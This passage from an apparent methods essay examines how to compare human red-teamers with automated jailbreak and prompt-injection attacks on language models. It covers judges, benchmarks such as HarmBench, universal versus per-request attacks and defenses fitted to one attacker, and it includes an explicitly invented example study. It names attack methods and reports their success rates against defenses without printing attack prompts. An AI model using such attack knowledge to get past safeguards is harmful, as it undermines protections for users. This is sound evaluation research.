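In the worked example, the judge flags 44.5% of the algorithm's attempts. People reading 100 of the flagged attempts would find about 61 real successes, and people reading 100 of the unflagged ones would find about five. The algorithm's estimated success rate is then 0.445 × 0.61 + 0.555 × 0.05, or 30%, with a margin of error of about five points. Repeating this with 200 human attempts would give an estimate for the red-teamers. Many researchers review only the flagged responses, which removes the false alarms but leaves out successes the judge missed. Those may be more common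 for either the algorithm or the red-teamers.

This estimate applies to single attempts. When a behavior counts as broken if any of hundreds of attempts succeeds, reviewers need to check the flagged responses for each behavior until they find a real success or run out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per behavior. In its data, people found 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses flagged by StrongREJECT's grading model harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its statement that most responses got low ratings fits the counts.) If that 22% applied independently to each response, ten flagged responses would contain at least one real success 91% of the time. A program can supply ten flagged responses for almost any behavior, but a person who stops after the first apparent success supplies only one. If reviewers reject that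 response, the person has no success for that behavior, while a program with one rejected response still has nine others that could count.

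## Which harmful requests and which defenses are tested

Even with an accurate judge and equal budgets, the choice of requests and defended models can bias a comparison toward human red-teamers or algorithms. For example, human red-teamers might succeed on 80% of requests in category A and 40% in category B, while an algorithm succeeds on 40% in A and 80% in B.

| Mix of requests | Human red-teamers | Algorithm |
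|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 68% | 52% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 60% | 60% |
| 30% A, 70% B | 52% | 68% |

Neither attacker gets better or worse from one row to the next. For any number of categories, the human lead is:

- human lead = sum over categories of w × (h − a)

Here w is a category's share of the requests, and h and a are the human and automated success rates in it. In the example, drawing 10% of the requests from B instead of A reduces the human lead by 8 points.

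Human and automated attackers differ in which requests they handle well. Li and colleagues found that requests for harassment or bullying were harder for their six attack programs than for their red-teamers. One red-teamer wrote that a favorite trick against CYGNET was especially useful for insulting messages, so the red-teamers may have had a method suited to this category.

Harassment accounted for only 21 of the study's 240 HarmBench requests, compared with 54 for misinformation, 53 for illegal activities and 52 for cybercrime. Even if people had succeeded on all 21 and the programs on none, the category would have added less than 9 points to the human lead, which ranged from 19.6 to 65.4 points. If half the requests had been for harassment, the same difference in success rates on those requests would have added almost six times as much.

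Comparing success rates between categories is risky because one category may contain easier requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The harassment finding doesn't have this problem because both sides faced the same requests, but there were 21 of them, so each one moves a success rate by almost five points.

### How researchers build a benchmark

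Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a common test for automated attacks. They counted at least nine different test setups in earlier papers, which made the published results impossible to compare. They had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They dropped or changed requests that people might well make for good reasons, such as requests for encryption code, which is useful for both security software and ransomware.

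Of the 400 text requests, 200 are "standard" requests that stand alone, 100 are "contextual" requests that come with background material, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. GCG succeeded against Vicuna 7B on 90% of standard requests, 80% of contextual ones and 2% of copyright ones, for an overall rate of 65.5%. Li and colleagues left out the copyright requests, which succeed only if the model reproduces the protected text. Without them, GCG's overall rate would have been 86.7%.

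HarmBench's results also include a reversal like the one in the example. The table shows average success rates across 29 models. The human-written templates are jailbreaks that people had posted online, with each request inserted unchanged. In the automated attack, Zero-Shot, a language model writes prompts without trying them on the target.

| Attack | Standard requests | Contextual requests |
|---|---|---|
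| Human-written templates | 31.9% | 41.4% |
| Zero-Shot | 25.4% | 43.7% |
| Plain request | 23.9% | 46.2% |

The human templates did better on standard requests and the program did better on contextual ones, so the program would have done better overall if about three-quarters of the requests had been contextual. Neither did better than sending the plain request on contextual ones. The templates are a poor stand-in for a human red-teamer, who could have dropped the template after seeing it fail.

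HarmBench suits automated attacks in several ways. Each request is a complete, specific sentence that a program can take as input. Researchers must not tune an attack by hand for each behavior, because it would then no longer be automated, but red-teamers tailor their attacks to each request. The requests also cover many unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues point out that malicious people usually want information about a few harmful behaviors, not 240. A red-teamer who moves from malware to fraud to chemistry often works outside their expertise, but this is less of a problem for a program, which treats each request as a new string of text.

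Other test sets favor automated attacks more directly. Nasr and colleagues describe how the developers of StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase. A gradient-based attack can optimize for that exact phrase. When a request has many possible harmful answers, the attack usually targets an opening that agrees to the request and relies on the model to supply the rest.

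Near-duplicate requests can also bias a test. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench, the benchmark published with GCG, when they treated different wordings of one behavior as the same. A person who has succeeded on one version can reuse the attack on the next, while standard GCG starts over each time. Attacks on near-duplicates also tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are less precise than they would be with the same number of distinct requests.

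Many test requests ask for information that a real attacker could find without a jailbreak. One of the HarmBench researchers tried short Google searches on 20 randomly chosen requests from each set and found answers to 10 from AdvBench, 11 from MaliciousInstruct (the set used to test generation exploitation), and none of HarmBench's contextual requests. A comparison meant to predict misuse should therefore give contextual requests more weight than HarmBench does.

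### Requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues, who compared the 17 jailbreak methods described earlier, used 160 requests covering 16 kinds of prohibited use, ten for each. They based the categories on the policies of five large companies. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps.

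They examined the ten "political activities" requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request, might violate it for seven, and clearly would not for two. Several of the borderline requests ask whether the model *can* do something, so a model that answers "yes" hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Another asks for campaign materials without mentioning politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly violated the policy. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as evidence that OpenAI's ban on political uses wasn't working.

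Plain requests from the full set succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%. Requests that succeed without a jailbreak make human red-teamers and algorithms look more alike, because both succeed on them. Suppose 31% of requests succeed for any attacker, and people succeed on 80% of the other requests while an algorithm succeeds on 40%. The measured rates are then 86.2% and 58.6%, so the human lead shrinks from 40 points to 27.6.

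Harmless requests may also favor whoever tries the plain wording first. One of the Scale AI red-teamers advised starting that way. HarmBench has a plain-request baseline, but Li and colleagues did not include it among their six programs. The omission probably made little difference to their result, since more than 90% of the human successes took more than one turn.

Results on borderline requests can also depend on the number of turns. Llama 3 offered to help with the campaign materials but asked for more details. A person could supply them in the next message and perhaps get a response that clearly broke the policy, while a program limited to one message would get only the offer, which some judges might count as a success.

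It is safer to ask reviewers who haven't seen the results whether a full answer to each request would break the stated policy than to remove every request that the model answers in its plain wording. Removing those requests would also discard harmful ones that a weak model fails to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise recommend checking that complying with each request would meet the study's definition of success.

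### The biosecurity experiment

Li and colleagues assigned requests to their red-teamers in most of their study, but in the biosecurity experiment the red-teamers chose their own. The target was Llama 3 8B Instruct after RMU, a form of machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. The researchers sampled 43 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused, and turned them into open questions.

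The red-teamers, who had no biosecurity training, shared 240 hours instead of having 30 minutes per attempt. They could choose any question that nobody else had taken. The six programs attempted every question using their default settings.

The human success rate was 39.6 points (17 questions) higher than the best program's and 25.6 points (11 questions) higher than that of all six programs combined. The paper also reports that people succeeded less often here than against any of the HarmBench defenses. The only counts that fit these statements and the rounding are 22 successes for people (51.2%), 5 for the best program (11.6%) and 11 for the six programs combined (25.6%). With so few questions, the 25.6-point lead has a margin of error of about 20 points.

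The counts suggest that the researchers divided successes by all 43 questions, so people gained nothing by skipping one. Free choice would have inflated the human rate more if they had divided by the number of questions attempted, but it still lets people spend their time where it is most productive. Suppose that 20 of the questions take three hours each and the other 23 take 30 hours each. If people divide 240 hours equally among all 43, they spend about five and a half hours on each and answer only the 20 easy ones, or 47%. If they can recognize the easy questions, they finish those in 60 hours and use the other 180 to answer six hard ones, which raises their rate to 60%. That 14-point gain would be more than half of their lead over the combined programs. Programs at default settings can't shift effort between questions in this way.

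The real gain may have been smaller. If the average of 20.5 minutes per successful submission includes all the work on the 22 solved questions, about 232 hours were left for the other 21, or 11 hours each, so people had plenty of time to try the hard questions. But the average may cover only the final, successful conversation, since 30 minutes had proved too short for these questions. A log of hours spent on each question would show which reading is right.

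The lack of a time limit is probably a bigger problem than the free choice of questions. People spent an average of 5.6 hours per question, 11 times what they were allowed for each HarmBench attempt.

The task may have been a poor fit for some of the automated attacks too. GCG usually tries to make the model open its response agreeably, which helps when the model knows the answer but refuses to give it. RMU is meant to remove that knowledge, so a model that agrees to help may still get the biology wrong. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success even if the content is faulty, but these questions have correct answers.

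### One prompt per request or one prompt for all

An attacker can write a new prompt for each request or look for a universal jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the two success rates this allows. For a given set of prompts:

- per-request rate = share of requests on which at least one prompt works
- universal rate = share of requests on which the best single prompt works

If three prompts each work on a different third of the requests, the per-request rate is 100% and the universal rate is 33%. The per-request rate is never the lower of the two, because it lets the attacker switch prompts when one fails. The label "Top-1" can mean either rate, since Chu and colleagues use it for a per-request rate and the GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the score of the best template. A study that credited red-teamers for any prompt that worked but credited an algorithm only for its best template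 would favor the red-teamers.

HarmBench divides the number of successful prompts by the number of prompts tried, so its scores for human-written templates give the average success rate across templates, not the success rate of the best one.

Mazeika and colleagues tested GCG with a new string for each request and with a single string for many requests. On Vicuna 7B, the single string succeeded almost as often, at 61.5% compared with 65.5%. On Llama 2 70B Chat, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the request-specific strings. The same algorithm can therefore look much weaker in a study that requires universal attacks, especially against a well-protected model.

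Requiring a new attack for each request favors attackers that can repeat the same work with little effort. GCG takes about 20 minutes per request on a 7B model, so 240 requests take 80 hours on one chip or eight hours on ten. A person spending up to 30 minutes on each would need as much as 120 hours, and people tire. A universal attack takes much more work at the start and very little for each additional request. People may be better at writing universal attacks, because someone who understands why an attack worked can turn that idea into a template for any subject. GCG doesn't use that kind of understanding and has to find a single string that works on many requests at once.

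Human red-teamers can reuse an attack across requests. One of the Scale AI red-teamers used the same stylized input in many submissions against CYGNET, so even the per-request human success rates benefited from earlier work on other requests. In Li and colleagues' runs, GCG carried nothing over from one request to another.

### Defenses fitted to one side's attacks

The choice of defense, like the choice of requests, can determine which attack method succeeds more often. Mazeika and colleagues created a defense called R2D2 by training a model to refuse a pool of attacks that GCG kept updating against it. The table compares attack success rates on R2D2 with those on Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no training to refuse harmful requests, and Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained over several rounds of attacks by people.

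| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |

TAP, like PAIR, has a language model revise its prompts after seeing the target's replies. Both lost much less to R2D2 than GCG did.

On Zephyr, the human-written templates did slightly worse than GCG but better than PAIR. On R2D2, they did better than GCG but far worse than PAIR. So a researcher who tested R2D2 could conclude that people do better than programs or that they do worse, depending on whether the comparison used GCG or PAIR.

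The templates did no better on R2D2 than the plain request, which suggests that the disguises had stopped working. PAIR and TAP are a better guide to human red-teamers because they also react to the target. The PAIR and TAP results suggest that training against GCG would do little to stop human red-teamers, though the experiment included no direct test of this.

Developers can also fit a defense to human attacks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests and the human-written templates on 0.8%. Meta's training against human attacks may be part of the reason, although Llama 2 differs from Zephyr in many other ways. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo give a closer comparison. Between the June and November 2023 versions, the templates' success rate fell from 24.5% to 2.8%, while the rate for plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. The rate for strings that GCG had developed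 on other models rose slightly, from 38.9% to 42.5%. OpenAI may have trained the newer version to recognize well-known templates, but HarmBench didn't test this explanation. Comparing posted jailbreaks with GCG on the November version would have shown a large lead for GCG.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding defenses trained against a particular attack, but a subtler selection bias remains. Researchers tend to publish a defense after showing that standard automated attacks fail against it, and Li and colleagues note that recent defenses had cut attack success to nearly 0% on benchmarks made up of such attacks. A study that picks its targets from published defenses therefore picks cases where these attacks do badly, while nobody has screened the defenses against skilled people. Some of the human lead in such a study would come from this selection, and testing the same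 attackers on the undefended models would show how much.

Nasr and colleagues found that such low rates rose when the attacks changed. One of their 12 defenses, RPO, is a protective prompt that its developers had optimized against earlier attacks and other automated ones. Against it, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests and a gradient-based attack on 96%. Two other defenses, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, held AgentDojo's ready-made attacks to success rates as low as 1%. The search attack had a headline success rate above 95% against both, though it did less well on GPT-5 Mini. Contestants found 265 successful attacks against the first and 178 against the second.

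To get these results, Nasr and colleagues chose, for each defense, the attack they thought most likely to work. This keeps a defense from looking strong only because its developers prepared for one algorithm. But it also means that the success rates of these automated attacks partly reflect the judgment of human experts.

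## Designing a comparison that isolates the attacker

Suppose a company has added defenses to its AI agents and wants to know whether security professionals or an attack program would break more of them. To find out, researchers have to keep everything except the attacker as equal as they can and make most of their decisions before the first attack. The study that follows and its results are invented.

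### The question and the estimand

The researchers want to know which attacker breaks more scenarios when both have the same access and 20 messages per scenario. The estimand is:

- gap = Pr[a random professional breaks a random scenario within 20 messages] − Pr[a random run of the program does]

This wording refers to one professional at a time, so it excludes a pooled human rate, and it treats one run of the program as the counterpart of one person. Anyone who gives up after six messages counts as not having broken the scenario. The researchers also have to name the population that each "random" draw comes from. A rubric in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) can help, since it prompts evaluators to state their assumptions about an attacker's capability, motivation and constraints.

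The comparison uses 20 messages because a person can send roughly that many in half an hour. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people had 45 minutes each and averaged 4.1 attacks of 6.7 turns, or about 27 messages per person. At that pace, 20 messages take about 33 minutes.

Fixing the budget in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever budget gives the result they prefer. They can still report results at other budgets, but should correct for having made several comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every pair of models tested.

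### Scenarios and people

The researchers write 150 scenarios and set 30 aside for practice. The other 120 each have a different target behavior, so nobody can elicit a behavior from one model and reuse the attack on another. The researchers choose the defended models before seeing how any attack performs on them.

The researchers recruit 60 professionals with at least a year of security work and randomly assign each one ten scenarios, in random order, so that five people attack every scenario. Random assignment prevents people from choosing easy targets, and the random order stops fatigue and learning from affecting some scenarios more than others. Random assignment can't make the 60 people typical of all professionals, so the researchers report how they recruited the participants and what experience the participants had.

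The program attacks all 120 scenarios in each of ten runs, and each run starts with a different random seed. If the program can learn from one scenario to the next, it is allowed to, because people do the same.

### Access, instructions and pay

The human red-teamers and the attack program send messages through the same gateway, which returns the target's full reply and an automatic verdict. Neither side sees the model's weights or output probabilities. Both receive the same description of the defense, the same definition of success and the same 30 practice scenarios. Engineers may tune the program on the practice scenarios but must freeze it before the test, and the researchers record the hours spent on tuning and on practice.

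Instructions need to be controlled as carefully as access. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, a typical change of target model shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of risk named in the instructions shifted them by a factor of about 1.24. The researchers running the comparison therefore give both sides the same core text and publish it with any additions, such as the output format the program needs.

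Professionals receive a flat fee for completing all ten scenarios and the same bonus for each one they break, with no extra prize for short or clever attacks.

### Attempts, budgets and judging

The gateway records every message, reply, verdict and time, including those in conversations that people abandon. Professionals draft their messages inside the test window and are not allowed to try out ideas on other chatbots. The program continues to 500 messages per scenario, and its first 20 are used for the matched comparison.

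| Messages per scenario | Professionals | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 27% | 18% |
| 10 | 44% | 35% |
| 20 | 58% | 49% |
| 500 | not tested | 78% |

Professionals lead the automated program by nine points at 20 messages. But at $60 an hour, those 20 messages cost about $33 per scenario, while 500 automated messages at 1 cent each cost $5. Someone choosing on price would prefer the program, so the researchers report both comparisons.

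The judge that decides the published result plays no part in the attacks. If the goal is an action, a program checks whether it happened. If the goal is a text, trained reviewers see the request and the target's replies, in random order and without the attacker's messages. They read every reply that an automatic filter flags and a random sample of the rest. They also guess whether the attacker was a person or an algorithm. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and the researchers report this.

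The researchers choose the judge and the success threshold before they collect data. Wan and colleagues scored the same outputs with eight evaluation methods. The choice of method and threshold changed the success rates and, in one comparison, changed which of two models looked more robust.

### Analysis by scenario and by person

Both sides attack the same scenarios, so the analysis should compare them scenario by scenario. In a simple version, one professional and one run of the algorithm attack each of the 120 scenarios.

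| | Program succeeds | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional succeeds** | 70 | 21 |
| **Professional fails** | 11 | 18 |

The professionals' rate is 76% and the program's is 68%, but this eight-point lead could easily be luck. Only the 32 scenarios with different outcomes help show which side is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 32 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time.

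This paired test (McNemar's test) treats the scenarios as independent, but one unusually skilled professional may account for several of the 21. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows the same problem in a reading test with several questions per passage, where the standard error was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage.

A simple remedy is to resample whole people. A computer draws 60 professionals at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten results for each. It resamples the ten runs the same way, recalculates the gap, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps gives a confidence interval for these 120 scenarios. Generalizing to similar scenarios requires resampling the scenarios as well.

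A mixed model does the same job in one equation. It has fixed effects, such as the average difference between people and programs, and random effects for things that vary by chance, such as individual skill:

- log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × human + scenario + (scenario × human) + attacker

"Human" is 1 for a professional and 0 for the program. The scenario term represents difficulty, the next term lets the human advantage vary by scenario, and the attacker term represents the skill of one person or the luck of one run. People and runs need separate variances because people probably differ more than runs do. The researchers convert β₁ into percentage points because few readers think in log odds.

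Feffer and colleagues fitted a model of this type with random effects for the target model, the kind of risk and the instruction template. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models to separate sources of variation in benchmark results and to estimate how hard each question is.

### How many scenarios and how many people

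Nasr and colleagues reported 75% for their best contestant and 69% for their search algorithm. To detect a gap of that size, a study that used different scenarios for each side would need:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.69 × 0.31) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 870 scenarios per side

The 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real gap of that size.

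Testing the person and the program on the same scenarios reduces the number needed, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. The study needs about 440 scenarios if the correlation between their results is 0.5, and about 610 if it is 0.3. It would need only about 120 in the extreme case where the program never breaks a scenario that the person misses. With 29 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more.

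These calculations assume one independent result per scenario. In the invented study, the uncertainty comes from five sources. The variances in the table are guesses that a pilot study would replace.

| Source of uncertainty | Assumed variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap varies between scenarios | 0.05 | 120 scenarios | 0.00042 |
| People differ in skill | 0.02 | 60 people | 0.00033 |
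| Luck in one person's session | 0.11 | 600 sessions | 0.00018 |
| Runs differ overall | 0.004 | 10 runs | 0.00040 |
| Luck in one run on one scenario | 0.11 | 1,200 results | 0.00009 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0014, and the square root of that is a standard error of 3.8 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points (2.8 × 3.8). Its observed nine-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16 points.

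If six professionals had each attacked 100 scenarios, the study would still have 600 sessions and cost about as much. But differences in skill would contribute ten times as much uncertainty, and the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would rise to 19 points. It is better to recruit more people and give each fewer scenarios. Extra runs cost little, and increasing the number of runs from 10 to 100 would lower the smallest detectable gap from 11 points to about nine.

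Detecting a six-point difference would require a study about three times as large, with roughly 370 scenarios, 190 professionals and 1,000 hours of attacks.

### What detailed logs can repair

Some existing comparisons can be improved without new attacks, provided that the researchers kept detailed records.

| Difference between the two sides | Repair from logs | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|---|
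| Rule for adding up attempts | Yes | Every attempt, in order |
| Number of attempts | Yes, by shortening the longer record | Every attempt, in order |
| Judge | Yes, by judging all replies again | The full replies |
| Mix of targets | Yes, by reweighting | Results from both sides on every kind of target |
| Access or knowledge of the defense | No | – |
| Instructions or incentives | No | – |
| Who took part | Only partly | Each person's skill and experience |

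Researchers can shorten a program's record of attempts, but they can't extend a person's. Reweighting also can't supply results for a kind of target that one side never attacked.

Differences in access and incentives cannot be corrected after the data is collected, because they influence what attackers write. If a contest offers a prize for short attacks, its logs contain attacks written to win that prize. Researchers cannot work out from those logs what the same contestants would have written for a different reward, or if they had known about the defense.

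Researchers often leave even correctable differences uncorrected. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits how they calculate them. They ran their own experiments because reanalyzing existing logs wasn't enough.

### Controls in recent studies and guidance

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used several of these controls in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. In penetration testing, hired attackers look for weaknesses in a computer network. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked the same university network of about 8,000 machines, all working from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers gave the professionals standard instructions and a flat $2,000, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They ran two versions of their own agent,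 ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

One version of ARTEMIS came second overall. The professional who came first had done substantial reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine, so the recorded time left out some of that person's work. Lin and colleagues also say that their sample was too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests.

Other researchers have each used one part of the design. Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned Gandalf players to models. Mulla and colleagues plotted manual against automated success on each Crucible challenge. This comparison pairs the results by target but doesn't remove self-selection.

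Guidance documents mostly address reporting and analysis:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, has a template with spaces for the confidence interval, the number of runs, the human baseline and whether anyone validated the automatic grader.
- NIST's draft AI 800-2 offers voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.
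- Feffer and colleagues recommend that red-teamers publish their instructions or, if the text is too dangerous to release, describe its length, examples, definitions and other features.

### When a fair comparison isn't worth the trouble

If the question is only whether someone can break a defense, most of this design is unnecessary. Nasr and colleagues deliberately let their attackers use large amounts of computing power, because security researchers want to measure the strength of the defense rather than the limits of the attacker. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't offer real computational security.

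This argument holds for successes if someone verifies them. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers could choose both the prompt and the phrase it had to elicit, and it learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. This raised its score but provided no useful information about the defense.

A failed attack provides little evidence of safety if the attack breaks safe models nearly as often as unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, five such failures are weaker evidence of safety than a single failure by a campaign that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. So if no attack succeeds, readers need to know the attackers' budgets, access and skill to interpret the result.

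A single success is also weak evidence of how often a model produces harmful output. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 independent prompts produce exactly one harmful output, Kaur's formula favors the lower rate by about seven to one, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. Readers will compare human and automated success rates published side by side, whatever the study's purpose.

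The cost of professional time is a more serious objection. The hypothetical study needs up to 330 hours of it to detect an 11-point gap. Attacking a model is also tiring. In *Dark and Bright Side*, participants rated effort highest of six workload measures, and one of the 20 stopped ten minutes early. Few research groups could fund the 1,000 hours needed to detect a six-point gap, and few would need to detect a gap that small.

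Larger gaps take much less data to detect. Li and colleagues' red-teamers beat the six programs by 43 points on the RR defense, and about 14 scenarios per side would be enough to detect that gap. The doubts about that result come from differences in turns, attempts and feedback, which a bigger sample wouldn't remove. A group with 30 hours of expert time would learn more from a small study with equal access than from a large one without it. Recording every attempt, freezing the program and hiding the attacker's identity from the judge take little effort at any scale.

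Equal conditions can also put one side at a disadvantage when the two work differently. In Lin and colleagues' study, 80% of the professionals found a serious weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble using the interface and missed the weakness. On an older server, the page would not load in the professionals' browsers and they gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Equal hours can also be a poor basis for comparison, since one of the other agents finished in under 20 minutes. A limit of 20 messages is natural for a person but severe for a search algorithm that needs dozens of failures to learn from.

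A second comparison is also worth running, in which each side works in its own way up to the same cost, with the same target, information and judge. The hypothetical study already has the program's results at 500 messages, but it would also have to let some professionals use their own tools and take more time. If the program trails under the matched limit but leads at equal cost, its advantage is cheap repetition, and a company using it should budget for thousands of messages.
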